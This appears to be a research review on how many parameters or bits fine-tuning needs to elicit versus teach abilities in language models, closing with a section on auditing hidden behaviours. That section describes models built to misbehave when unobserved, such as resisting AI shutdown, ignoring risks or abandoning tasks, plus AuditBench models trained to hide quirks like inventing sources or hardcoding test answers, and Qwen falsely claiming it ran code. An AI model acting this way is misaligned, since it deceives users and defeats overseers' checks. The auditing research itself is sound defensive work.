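In October 2026, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues retested TinyLoRA on ten models in *How Low Can You Go*. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91.7% on GSM8K with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and 90.9% when sampling tokens according to their probabilities. Reinforcement learning on up to 16 parameters added at most 0.4 points. Unlike the original experiment, theirs used MATH problems for training, shared one vector across all the weight matrices and set the learning rate by a formula. These differences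 don't affect the untrained score, which was already about as high as the 91% that Morris and colleagues reported after training 13 parameters.

The average over all six tests leaves more room for improvement, since the other five are harder than GSM8K. In the table of Morris and colleagues, the average rises by 14.9 points between the untrained and the fully trained model, and small adapters recover much of that rise:

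| Trained parameters | Average score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | 0% |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 49 | 49.6 | 62% |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 392 | 54.4 | 95% |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 96% |
| 7.6 billion (all) | 55.2 | 100% |

These shares are meaningful only if the adapters started from the model in the first row. In tests by Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, the Instruct model without further training averages 51.4 with greedy decoding and 48.4 with sampling. The two groups allowed solutions of different lengths, so a gap of a point or two means little. Even so, if the adapters started from the Instruct model, most of the 66% is the difference between two Alibaba models and did not come from training the 13 parameters.

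Results from the base model are better evidence that tiny updates work. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues found that, with sampled answers, reinforcement learning on four parameters raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem test drawn from MATH, by 6.9 points. With 256 parameters the gain was 16.9 points, more than half of the 28.5-point gain from LoRA with 81 million parameters.

### The information argument

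Morris and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to how much information the model must absorb under each method. The model generates the sampled solutions itself, so without their rewards they don't show it how to improve. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, and less when the outcome is predictable (about 0.8 bits if the model succeeds 76% of the time). Four samples therefore give at most four useful bits per problem.

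The information in a written solution is the number of bits needed to encode it using the model's own predictions. A 100-token solution contains 100 bits if the model gave each token a probability of one half, and many of those bits may concern wording and layout. Supervised fine-tuning cannot separate these details from the reasoning, so a small adapter uses up its capacity on both. In reinforcement learning, details unrelated to the reward vary from sample to sample and tend to cancel out, while features that lead to right answers accumulate.

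They offer this as a hypothesis, and the one-bit limit cannot be the whole explanation. Three passes through 7,500 problems, with four samples each, produce 90,000 rewards of at most one bit each. The adapter's 13 parameters, at 16 bits each, can store only 208 bits. Both methods therefore supply far more information than the adapter can hold, so the argument depends on its second part, the separation of useful features from incidental ones.

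A later experiment also suggests that having many bits per sample is not the obstacle. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, using ordinary LoRA on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B, and then trained a TinyLoRA student to imitate it. The student generated its own solutions and the teacher provided a signal for every token, much denser than one reward per solution. On mathematics, the student's training reward was about 10% higher than that of TinyLoRA trained directly with reinforcement learning for the same number of steps.

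The deciding factor may be whether the model being trained writes the text itself. It does in both reinforcement learning and this kind of distillation, but in supervised fine-tuning the solutions come from elsewhere. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training might behave differently on the model's own outputs. Fine-tuning a 13-parameter adapter on the model's own correct solutions would test this directly.

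### Guarantees from short updates

Zhu and colleagues wanted a small student because a short update makes it possible to prove a lower limit on accuracy on new problems. The similar bound that Aghajanyan and colleagues proved contained an unspecified constant, but this one can be computed. Suppose the update takes C bits to write down and there are m training problems. With probability at least 1 − δ, accuracy on new problems is below training accuracy by no more than about

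√((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

provided that the evaluation samples many solutions per problem. For an update of 208 bits, 7,500 problems and a δ of 5%, this comes to 0.10. An adapter with 91% accuracy in training would then have a guaranteed accuracy of only about 81%, less than the untrained Instruct model already achieves.

Zhu and colleagues therefore used much more data, between about 440,000 and 2.5 million problems in each of four areas: mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They also rounded each number in the adapter to one of five values, so that storing it takes about 2.3 bits. The resulting guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the untrained model's accuracy and within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy.

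The bound establishes only that the improvement carries over to new problems of the same kind. It doesn't establish their conclusion that training gave the model new capabilities, because the improvement could also carry over if training had brought out abilities the model already had. The proof also assumes that the untrained model was fixed before the training problems were drawn, which is false if those problems were in the model's pre-training data.

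### What the tiny updates changed

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the knowledge GSM8K requires, so that only its style has to change, perhaps towards longer answers. In their MATH runs, models with larger adapters tended to write longer answers and earn higher rewards. Zeng and colleagues' results from full reinforcement learning on the base Qwen2.5-7B are consistent with this. Before training, the model already checked its work, backtracked and divided problems into steps. These behaviours hardly became more frequent during training, while its answers grew slightly longer and its accuracy rose substantially.

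The strongest support comes from comparing greedy with sampled answers. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues found that the base model got 88.0% on GSM8K with greedy decoding but only 64.9% with sampling. Reinforcement learning on 16 parameters raised the sampled score by 12.7 points and the greedy score by 0.5. On MATH-500, the sampled score rose by 14.3 points and the greedy score by 3.7. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the model straying less often from its most probable tokens, which could already lead it to the right answers.

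By adjusting only two parameters, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues raised the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model with extra pre-training on mathematics, by 27.3 points. Many of the model's greedy answers had ended in a loop of repeated text, and part of the gain came from stopping these loops.

Those two values came from Bayesian optimisation, which does not use gradients. It tries one setting of the parameters, counts how many of 256 problems the model solves, fits a statistical model to all the results so far, and uses that to choose the next setting. With four parameters or fewer, it did at least as well as reinforcement learning on most of the base and mathematics models, using about 30% of the training compute. On the base Qwen2.5-7B, four parameters chosen this way added 10.3 points on MATH-500, compared with 6.9 for reinforcement learning. About 500 trials were enough,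 so good settings can't be very rare among the updates that TinyLoRA can express for this model. The advantage faded from eight parameters upwards, where the space of possible settings is too large to search well.

Reinforcement learning can do more than improve consistency. Zeng and colleagues gave Mistral-Small-24B up to 128 attempts at each competition problem. Full training raised the share of problems it solved at least once by 13 to 30 percentage points, depending on the number of attempts. If training had only made existing answers more frequent, the gap should have closed as attempts increased. Morris and colleagues do not report this test for their adapters, though it would be one of the better ways to find out whether training 13 parameters adds anything new.

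Qwen may also have seen similar problems in pre-training. Morris and colleagues raise this possibility because Qwen improves so much with so few parameters, and they cite *Reasoning or Memorization?* by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), but they don't test it. Zeng and colleagues' milder explanation is that Alibaba used a great deal of synthetic text in pre-training, which taught the models to follow instructions and reflect on their work. If Qwen memorised problems, its scores overstate its ability and its accuracy should drop on newly written problems, whereas ability gained from practice with the general form of such problems would be real and should carry over to new ones. A tiny update could be enough in either case, so the parameter count doesn't show which explanation is right.

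Morris and colleagues estimate that Llama models need about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Llama reached 85% on GSM8K with about 500 trained parameters and barely improved with fewer than five. Among the 3-billion-parameter versions, training 100 parameters brought Llama to 60% and Qwen to 74%.

Llama may need more trained parameters partly because it is a poor match for TinyLoRA's random subspace, so the higher count does not show that it lacks ten times as much knowledge. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues found that training up to four TinyLoRA parameters by reinforcement learning changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B by at most 1.9 points. Ordinary LoRA, with the same training problems, raised both models' greedy GSM8K scores by about 19 points. They infer that the useful directions for these models lie outside TinyLoRA's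 random subspace. The training problems were also very hard for Llama. It solved about 3% of them, and in 90% of its groups of four solutions every reward was the same, so those groups gave GRPO no training signal.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also fits poorly with the idea that a model with more knowledge needs fewer trained parameters. It had extra pre-training on mathematics, yet in Morris and colleagues' table, training 196 parameters recovers only 29% of its average gain, compared with 87% for the general model of the same size. The doubtful baseline may account for some of this difference.

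### Different counts for the same model and task

Even with the 76% baseline, the results make it hard to treat a parameter count as a property of only the model and the task, because it also seems to depend on the training method. If full training reaches 95% on GSM8K, the 90% standard used for d90 requires a score of 85.5%. Reinforcement learning passes that score with 13 parameters, while supervised fine-tuning reaches only 84% with 120, although the model has the same knowledge before training in both cases. If the untrained model instead scores about 91%, as in the October tests, it already meets the standard and its d90 is zero.

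Reinforcement learning rewards any solution that ends in the right answer, so the model can keep its own way of writing and change only what prevents it from succeeding. Supervised fine-tuning also trains the model to reproduce someone else's text. In the Gemma experiments, the same dependence on what the model must learn appeared within supervised training.

The number format also affects the result. When Morris and colleagues limited the total size of an update in bytes, 32-bit numbers did better than 16-bit ones, even though only half as many fit.

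Reinforcement learning seems the better of the two objectives for estimating a model's existing knowledge, because the parameter count does not include what the model needs to learn another writer's wording. But it works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that uses the right method but always writes its answers in a form the checker rejects gets no reward, so its GRPO gradient is zero, the same as for a model that cannot do arithmetic.

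## Counting parameters and bits to tell latent from newly taught abilities

A model that lacks a dangerous skill can get the same test score as one that needs only a little fine-tuning to show it, but the two pose very different risks. Parameter counts, which earlier experiments used, don't reliably separate these cases because they also depend on the training method and the training text. Donoway and colleagues instead count the bits of information that a model absorbs from its training data.

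### Closing the gap with randomly chosen parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) treats elicitation as fine-tuning with a tight limit on information. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between the pre-trained and the fully fine-tuned model, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. Like d90, these counts are upper bounds. However, measuring the share of the gap closed avoids d90's weakness on tasks where always giving the same answer already scores well.

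The share of the gap closed fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve in the logarithm of the number of trained parameters. For example, if 100 parameters closed half the gap and 10,000 closed 95%, the curve would predict about 19% for 10 parameters and 81% for 1,000. The same kind of curve fits across task formats, subject areas, model families and sizes, including reasoning models.

That generality helps predict how much a small update will achieve, but it makes the curve's shape a poor test of prior knowledge. If latent and missing abilities both give S-shaped curves, only the curves' position or steepness can separate them. The study suggests that these features might distinguish elicitation from teaching, but does not claim to have established this.

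### From parameters to bits

A 32-bit parameter could in principle hold 32 bits of information about a task, but training rarely stores nearly that much in it. The amount depends on how the parameter affects the model's predictions and whether the training algorithm can find a good value for it. Two updates with the same number of parameters can therefore contain very different amounts of information.

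Donoway and colleagues measure the information from the training losses, using a quantity they call excess description length (EDL). Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss on example i, in bits, just before it trains on that example. After training ends, let L be the average loss on new examples of the same kind. For n training examples,

EDL = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ − nL.

Suppose a model trains on three examples, with losses of 2, 1 and 0.5 bits, and its final test loss is 0.4 bits per example. The training losses add up to 3.5 bits. The finished model's total loss on three new examples would be 1.2 bits, so the EDL is 3.5 − 1.2 = 2.3 bits.

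The sum of the losses is the length of the prequential code for the labels. Part of that length encodes details that even the finished model can't predict. Subtracting nL removes this part and leaves the information that improved the model's predictions in general.

The sum includes only the first encounter with each example, but training can make many passes over the same data. If more passes lower the test loss from 0.4 to 0.1, the EDL rises to 3.2 bits because the model has learned more from the same three labels.

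### Why a low value is ambiguous

The table shows four invented cases with three training examples each. Every question has four possible answers, so a uniform guess costs 2 bits.

| Case | Losses before training on each example | Final test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model already shows the ability | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| One example brings out a latent ability | 2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
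| Teaching has barely begun | 2, 1.9, 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| The labels are random | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |

With random labels, earlier examples don't help predict the next label, so the loss on each label is 2 bits. The loss on new labels is still 2 bits after training, so the difference is zero. Memorising every training label wouldn't change this, because the sum includes only the loss on each label before the model saw it. Intrinsic dimension, by contrast, rose steeply when the network of Li and colleagues had to memorise random labels.

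Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected EDL of random labels is zero, but their argument for models that memorise relies on a theorem that assumes training never makes predictions on new data worse on average. A model that memorises random labels can become confidently wrong on new examples, which raises its test loss above that of guessing and makes the EDL negative. The result holds if training stops before overfitting.

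An EDL of zero can mean that the model already performs the task perfectly or that there was nothing to learn, and a small value can mean that teaching has hardly started. EDL is therefore informative only alongside the performance reached. When training elicits an ability the model already has, performance improves a lot while EDL stays low.

If a model is trained on some people's phone numbers and tested on other people's, it can memorise every number in the training set and still have an EDL near zero, apart from what it learned about the format. A test of how much the model learned about particular facts must ask about those same facts in different words.

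The measure also depends on the training settings. In the first example above, a lower learning rate might give losses of 2, 1.6 and 1.2. If further passes brought the test loss down to the same 0.4, the EDL would be 3.6 bits instead of 2.3, even though the model started with the same knowledge and ended up performing equally well. Donoway and colleagues advise using the same training algorithm in every comparison. Their theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't yet apply to the reinforcement learning used with TinyLoRA.

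### How the total grows with the number of examples

One example can improve a model greatly if the model already has the ability and is unsure only which response the task calls for. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might give the sum, or it might describe the question as simple addition. Suppose there are eight equally likely ways to respond, each leading to a different answer, and the first example shows which one is wanted. Encoding that example's label takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the model then gets everything right, each later label takes 3 fewer bits to encode than it would have without the example.

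Donoway and colleagues say that one example can contribute at most the logarithm of the number of possible labels, which would be 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer. This limit holds only on average. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 1/8 and the label is "yes", the label provides 3 bits.

An ability with many separate parts takes longer to learn. In another of their toy models, a task has K concepts, and the model learns each one from the first example that contains it. A concept it hasn't learned adds Δ bits to the loss. After n random examples, a share of about e^(−n/K) of the concepts remains unseen. Ignoring the loss that never goes away, the training labels have cost KΔ(1 − e^(−n/K)) bits in total, and the test loss is Δe^(−n/K). Therefore

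EDL ≈ KΔ[1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)].

For 100 concepts worth 10 bits each, the formula gives:

| Training examples | EDL in bits | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 90 | 1.8 |
| 179 | 534 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

Encoding the first ten labels takes about 95 bits. The model then still lacks 90% of the concepts, so encoding ten new labels would take about 90 bits, and the EDL is only 5 bits. The EDL per example rises while each new concept makes the rest of the training more useful, and falls once most examples repeat what the model has learned. Donoway and colleagues propose this rise as a sign of teaching. In elicitation, the EDL per example should fall from the start.

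The peak comes at about 1.79 examples per missing concept, so for a model that lacks three concepts it would come at about five examples. An experimenter whose smallest training set had ten examples would see only the decline and might conclude that the ability was latent. The test therefore needs very small training sets, and even then it measures how many separate things the model has to learn, which is a matter of degree.

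Learning the answer format can also produce rapid early improvement that looks like elicitation, even when the model lacks the underlying ability. Donoway and colleagues recommend computing the loss on the answer tokens alone, or teaching the format beforehand.

### Giving a model the missing knowledge first

*Bits That Count*, presented at ICML 2026, applies EDL to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough for it to reach a large share of its best performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

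For most natural tasks, nobody knows independently whether a model had the ability before fine-tuning. Researchers who label a task "elicitation" because it needs few bits cannot then use the low bit count as evidence for the label. Controlled experiments avoid this circularity by varying the model's prior knowledge while keeping the target task the same.

In their summary of the experiments accompanying the theory, Donoway and colleagues describe one such intervention, in which they taught a model multiplication in operator notation and then measured how much information it needed for a related target task. The earlier lesson changed the task's pattern from teaching to elicitation and lowered the information thresholds by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. They report that the two patterns held across Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a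 1-billion-parameter model called TinyStories. When they shuffled the labels at random, the EDL fell to nearly zero.

This is the best evidence that EDL depends on what a model knew beforehand and not only on how hard the task is. The result may not extend to knowledge from pre-training. The experimenters had taught the skill deliberately and recently, in a form close to the one they tested, but a model may have seen a skill in pre-training only in scattered and incomplete forms. Such a skill might be latent and still take many examples to bring out.

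### When an adapter is too small

In the same work, Donoway and colleagues predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning by dividing the EDL by the number of trained parameters and checking whether the result exceeds a threshold. They put this threshold at about 1 bit per parameter or more for teaching and about 0.01 to 0.1 for elicitation.

For example, a LoRA adapter with an inner width of 8 on one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 65,536 parameters. If a new ability takes 100,000 bits, the adapter would have to store about 1.5 bits per parameter, which may be more than it can hold. Doubling the width to 16 lowers the requirement to about 0.76 bits per parameter.

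The teaching threshold is close to a separate estimate of storage capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled sets of facts, such as the capital of a country, and found that they store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter is rounded to 8 bits. Their estimate is for a whole model and the teaching threshold is for a small addition to one, but both suggest that a model uses only a small part of a parameter's nominal 16 or 32 bits.

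The elicitation threshold is harder to explain. An adapter has the same number of parameters whether the ability is latent or new, so one might expect the same limit in both cases. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis of the thresholds is still an open question.

If the thresholds are right, the number of parameters an adapter needs to match full fine-tuning may not show whether an ability was latent or newly taught. Suppose that teaching a new ability takes 10,000 bits, at 1 bit per parameter. The adapter then needs 10,000 parameters. If the ability is latent, it might take only 100 bits, but at 0.01 bits per parameter the adapter again needs 10,000, because the bits required and the threshold have both fallen by a factor of 100.

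*The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (November 2026) also found that the information in the data does not determine the size of the update. A model learned to assign one of 16 labels to each of 128 pairs of items. Choosing one label at random takes 4 bits, so the labels contained 4 bits in total when a single choice determined all of them, and 512 bits when each pair's label was chosen separately. The other conditions contained 64, 128 and 256 bits.

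A prequential code, the same kind of calculation that underlies EDL, ranked the five conditions correctly, and its estimates were 1.1 to 3.5 times the true values. The experimenters also measured a "behavioral rate", based on how far they could compress the trained update while still meeting a 90% performance standard. The behavioral rate did not follow the same order in any simple way. Bit counts from the losses thus measured the information in the data fairly well, but they did not predict how compactly the weights could store what the model had learned.

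### Adding new facts through LoRA

The experiments on new facts offer some evidence that unfamiliar material needs larger updates. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) reported that LoRA preserves more of a model's other abilities partly because it learns less of the new material. *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (Zheng, Warichet et al., 2026) tested this on facts the model could not have known.

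The researchers took map data for 14 small cities and replaced every name with an invented code. The facts were things like which road is nearest to a given place. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 got 9.9% of the test questions right, against about 10.4% for guessing. They trained it on 1,938 questions with answers, and tested it on 900 questions that asked for the same facts in different words. They used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision, and compared several ranks with full fine-tuning. For each method, the table gives the checkpoints whose accuracy came closest to 95%.

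| Method | Accuracy on reworded questions | Share of performance on unrelated tests retained |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 76.1% | 96.9% |
| Rank 8 | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| Rank 16 | 93.3% | 89.9% |
| Rank 32 | 94.6% | 73.3% |
| Rank 64 | 90.4% | 38.8% |

Raising the rank from 8 to 16 helped a great deal, but full fine-tuning, which doesn't limit rank, taught the model the fewest facts. Full fine-tuning can make any weight change an adapter can, so its low score must come from the training settings, not a lack of capacity. The same could be true of rank 8. Even at 20 bits per answer, the training answers contain fewer than 40,000 bits, while a rank-8 adapter on a model of this size would typically have more than a million parameters. That is less than 0.04 bits per parameter, far below the threshold for teaching.

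Zheng and colleagues also found that the higher-rank adapters changed the weights more, so either the rank or the size of the change could explain the better recall and greater forgetting. Comparing adapters of different ranks at the same overall size of change would show which matters.

For contrast, Zheng and colleagues trained the model on about 94,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. Full fine-tuning, rank 16 and rank 32 all averaged between 42.0% and 42.6% on six mathematics tests. They suggest that a higher rank did not help because pre-training had already provided the necessary skills. But they did not try rank 8 on mathematics, and accuracy on the map facts also rose by only about a point between ranks 16 and 32. The two kinds of training differed more clearly in forgetting, which was slight at both ranks after the mathematics training.

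Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, varied rank over a wider range, from 2 to 1,024. They taught invented pairs of names and phone numbers to two 8-billion-parameter models, and separately taught the models statements that contradicted known facts. At a fixed rank, recall dropped as the number of items grew, and it dropped sooner at lower ranks. Higher ranks stored more in total, but the amount stored per parameter peaked at low ranks.

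They then gave the models a larger phone book and compared one large adapter with several small ones that had the same total number of parameters. The small adapters, each holding part of the phone book, recalled much more than the large one when the experimenters always activated the adapter that held the requested entry. Choosing the adapter gives the model some help by narrowing the search to one part of the phone book, but the result still makes it difficult to assign a fixed capacity to a given number of parameters.

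The form of the training text also mattered. Llama 3.1 8B scored an average of 5.9 after training on questions and answers about recent research papers, compared with 3.2 after training on the papers' original text.

Rank seems to matter less when the new material is more ordinary. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that the smallest LoRA adapters for a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model did only slightly worse than full training on questions about events before and after the model's original cutoff date. Larger adapters matched full training or did slightly better. Unlike random phone numbers, current events involve people, places and institutions that the model has already learned about.

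All these experiments compare tasks or adapters, whereas Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) compared facts within a single training run. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give the identifier codes of medical terms. Before training, they sampled several answers to each question and classed a fact as latent if the right code sometimes appeared. Over 20 passes through the data, the model's recall rose from 2.8% to 71.9%. At any given point, a latent fact that the model hadn't yet learned was about 2.6 times as likely to be learned next as one that had shown no sign of being stored.

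This design keeps the model, the training settings and the form of the question the same, which makes it more convincing than a comparison between mathematics and maps. But common medical terms may be easier to learn as well as more likely to be latent, so prior storage may not explain the whole effect. The 2.6-fold difference in learning speed is also modest compared with the 10- to 100-fold difference for multiplication. Learning a rule can improve a model's answers to many questions at once, while each identifier has to be learned separately, even if the model already stores a trace of it.

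### Small training sets that help only large models

If larger models have more latent abilities, a few examples should help them more. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on as few as 29 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The model with 32 billion parameters recovered substantial reasoning performance, while those with 1.5 and 7 billion gained little or got worse.

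The larger model also had more trainable parameters, which could have given it an advantage. To test this, the researchers trained a rank-one LoRA adapter on it, with only 0.03% as many trainable parameters. The model still improved substantially, so the gain did not depend on its greater training capacity. They conclude that general reasoning may already be partly latent in larger models.

The smaller models' loss on R1's held-out solutions fell, even though their reasoning scores barely rose or got worse. EDL is computed from losses, so it would count this improvement as absorbed information. Those bits might describe R1's wording and habits, so the comparison with performance has to use task scores as well as loss.

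The 2025 parameter study found the same kind of curve in small and large models. That need not conflict with this result, because the study measured the share of the gap to full fine-tuning that each model closed. If full fine-tuning helps a small model only a little, a few parameters can close most of the gap and still leave the model unable to do the task.

If a model doesn't benefit from 29 examples, that is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. The base Qwen2.5-7B model improved on competition mathematics when reinforcement learning on its own solutions adjusted only four of its parameters. R1's long solutions may be a poor way to bring out what a smaller model can do.

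## Training a small fraction of parameters to find hidden behaviours

A model can pass all its developers' tests and still misbehave in circumstances they didn't try. Searching through prompts for those circumstances is slow and may fail. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) propose a test that doesn't require knowing what triggers a behaviour. They train the model on examples of the behaviour they suspect, but let only a small part of an adapter change. If the model still picks up the behaviour and a suitable control does not, they infer that the model already had a tendency towards it. Earlier work distinguished between eliciting and teaching abilities, and they apply the same distinction to tendencies.

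### The procedure

The auditor collects a few hundred prompts, each paired with a response that blatantly shows the suspected behaviour. The auditor then attaches a LoRA adapter to the model and trains a random fraction of the adapter's parameters. After a fixed number of steps, the model answers new prompts, and a second language model judges how strongly the answers show the behaviour, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. The auditor repeats the training with the whole adapter and divides the score from partial training by the score from full training. Kane and colleagues call this ratio recovered elicitability. If training 5% of the parameters gives a score of 32 and training all of them gives 50, the ratio is 0.64.

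A high ratio means little by itself, because some behaviours are easy for any model to learn. The auditor therefore needs a control, which can be either another model that lacks the behaviour, trained on the same examples, or the same model trained on a behaviour that nobody suspects it of having.

Five percent of an adapter is still a lot of parameters. The adapter for Gemma 3 27B, one of the models tested, has a rank of 32 and covers all the attention and MLP matrices, so it has more than 200 million parameters. Five percent of that is more than 10 million, whereas TinyLoRA trained only 13 parameters.

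### Five models that misbehave when nobody is checking

For the first experiment, Kane and colleagues built five test models from Qwen3-8B, each with one bad habit: recommending instant gratification, ignoring risks, resisting the shutdown of AI systems, endorsing faulty arguments, or leaving long tasks unfinished. The habit appears only when the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, indicates that nobody reviews the answers. In one training example, an office worker who hasn't exercised for 12 years has signed up for a marathon next month and asks which hotel to book. The model warns about the risk of injury when the system prompt mentions an audit, but recommends a hotel near the start line when the prompt indicates that answers go out unfiltered. Each model has a control trained only on the good responses.

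They first tried to distinguish the models from their controls with ten prompts per behaviour, sampling each prompt 100 times. Half of the prompts supplied the start of the model's answer, such as "Honestly, the real reason I truncate multi-item tasks is", and half asked the model to continue a text about an assistant with the behaviour. A judge checked whether the model revealed the behaviour. These prompts did not distinguish the models from their controls, but limited training did. The main comparison trained 5% of the adapter's parameters.

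The ten prompts were easy to beat. A control model that has to continue the sentence about truncating tasks will probably produce a made-up reason too, so both models' answers may look like confessions. None of the prompts included the obvious trigger, an ordinary task with a mention that nobody would review the answer, which would have exposed all five habits. The experiment does show that limited training can reveal hidden habits without the trigger, though this would matter more if an auditor were unlikely to guess the trigger.

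Kane and colleagues also tested every model for every behaviour, to see whether each model's own habit stood out from the other four. This comparison failed to recover the laziness habit, possibly because a model can leave a list unfinished just by ending its answer early, which any model may learn easily. The scoring could add to the problem, because an answer gets the maximum score of 100 once 40% of the items are missing, so moderate and extreme laziness can get the same score.

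### Seven models from AuditBench

The second experiment used models from *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to confess. They also released smaller models based on Qwen3-14B, and Kane and colleagues screened 13 of these.

Under preregistered criteria, a model had to show its hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. The lower end of the confidence interval for the difference between its rate and that of ordinary Qwen3-14B also had to be above 20 percentage points. Seven models passed. Kane and colleagues then trained them on 200 examples of a behaviour related to the hidden one but different from it.

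| Hidden behaviour | Behaviour in the training examples |
|---|---|
| Scepticism about specific AI laws | Urging rapid deployment and dismissing safety reviews |
| Withholding help that could harm animals | Replacing requested meat dishes with vegan ones |
| Uncritical praise for Anthropic researchers | Endorsing plans that the user's own data contradict |
| Inventing sources on AI safety | Adding a false author to a reference the user supplied |
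| Encouraging emotional attachment | Claiming a lasting personal bond with the user |
| Defending the dignity of objects | Urging respectful treatment of old laptops |
| Hardcoding answers to impossible programming tests | Recommending a forbidden archive of answers |

Limited training separated all seven from ordinary Qwen3-14B. This is encouraging because a real auditor will rarely guess a behaviour exactly. The praise example is especially convincing because the sample training prompt comes from a bookshop manager and doesn't mention Anthropic. The false-author example is weaker because it concerns a paper on AI safety, the subject that triggers the hidden behaviour.

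The screening makes sense, since a model that doesn't show its advertised behaviour is a poor test case. But it also removed the models whose behaviour was subtle or infrequent, including those with a secret loyalty to Russia, a habit of flattery or a bias towards self-promotion. An auditor would most need help finding behaviours like these. Seven successes out of seven is also a small sample. A method that works 65% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding all seven times.

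Ordinary Qwen3-14B is also a weak control. It has had none of the AuditBench models' extra fine-tuning, which could make a model easier to push towards unusual responses of any kind. Another AuditBench model with an unrelated hidden behaviour would be a better control.

### Distress in Gemma

The remaining experiments used tendencies that nobody had deliberately trained into the models. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave models unsolvable number puzzles and rejected every answer. After seven rejections, more than 70% of conversations with Gemma 3 27B contained strong expressions of distress, such as announcing a breakdown in capital letters. The share was below 1% for every model tested outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

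Kane and colleagues trained Gemma, Qwen3 and OLMo 3.1 on examples of an assistant breaking down in distress over hard puzzles. They report that Gemma stood out from the other two when they trained 15–25% of the adapter's parameters. They also trained Gemma on two control behaviours, answering English prompts in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence. Training 5% of the parameters was enough to separate distress from these controls, with Gemma's distress score rising to 35 while both control scores stayed below 1.

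Both comparisons used the same distress examples and training settings, so Gemma's scores should have been similar. The different fractions probably reflect the different controls, or different judgements of what counts as a clear separation. An auditor therefore can't assume that a fraction that works in one comparison will work in another. Greek answers began to appear at 10% and birds at 15%, so the control behaviours were emerging in the same range that best separated Gemma from the other models.

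The reported ratio for distress at 5% is 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.27, but this overstates how well the method works. Gemma scored 15 before any training and only 39 after full training, so the untrained model already has a ratio of 15/39, or 0.38. Subtracting the starting score from both the 5% score and the full-training score gives (35 − 15)/(39 − 15), or about 0.83. Full training also peaked at 61 after 20 steps before declining, and using that peak would lower the corrected ratio to about 0.43. Both controls remain at zero under any of these calculations, so the ordering of the behaviours is more trustworthy than the size of the ratio.

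### Fabricated code execution in Qwen

The last experiment checked the method against a large prompt search by another team. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to find single prompts that make open models behave strangely. The search found prompts that lead Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to claim it has run code when it hasn't. It found none that make the model lash out at the user (in about a million attempts) or recommend hard drugs (in about 920,000). If limited training detects existing tendencies, Qwen should learn to make false claims about running code more easily than it learns the other two behaviours.

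Fabricated execution appeared with fewer trained parameters than the two controls, lashing out and recommending hard drugs. Kane and colleagues used 500 examples of each behaviour, and the untrained model scored at most 1 out of 100 on all three. With 5% of the parameters trained, the ratio was 0.64 for fabricated execution and 0.00 for both controls. Lashing out first appeared at 10%, with a ratio of 0.24, and recommending hard drugs at 15%, with a ratio of 0.11. Unlike Gemma's distress, fabricated execution started near zero, so its starting score doesn't inflate its ratio.

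This is the best evidence for the method, because the outside search supplied a prediction and the model's tendency arose in its normal training. But the three behaviours differ in other ways. Developers train models specifically against abusing users and encouraging drug use, so those behaviours may be harder to train into Qwen. A false claim to have run some code also changes only part of an otherwise normal answer, while an angry reply changes nearly all of it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the examples about code, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the others. Better controls would be mild falsehoods of the same length and style that an equally large search had failed to find. It would also help to compare the model's loss on each set of examples before training, since a lower initial loss could explain faster learning.

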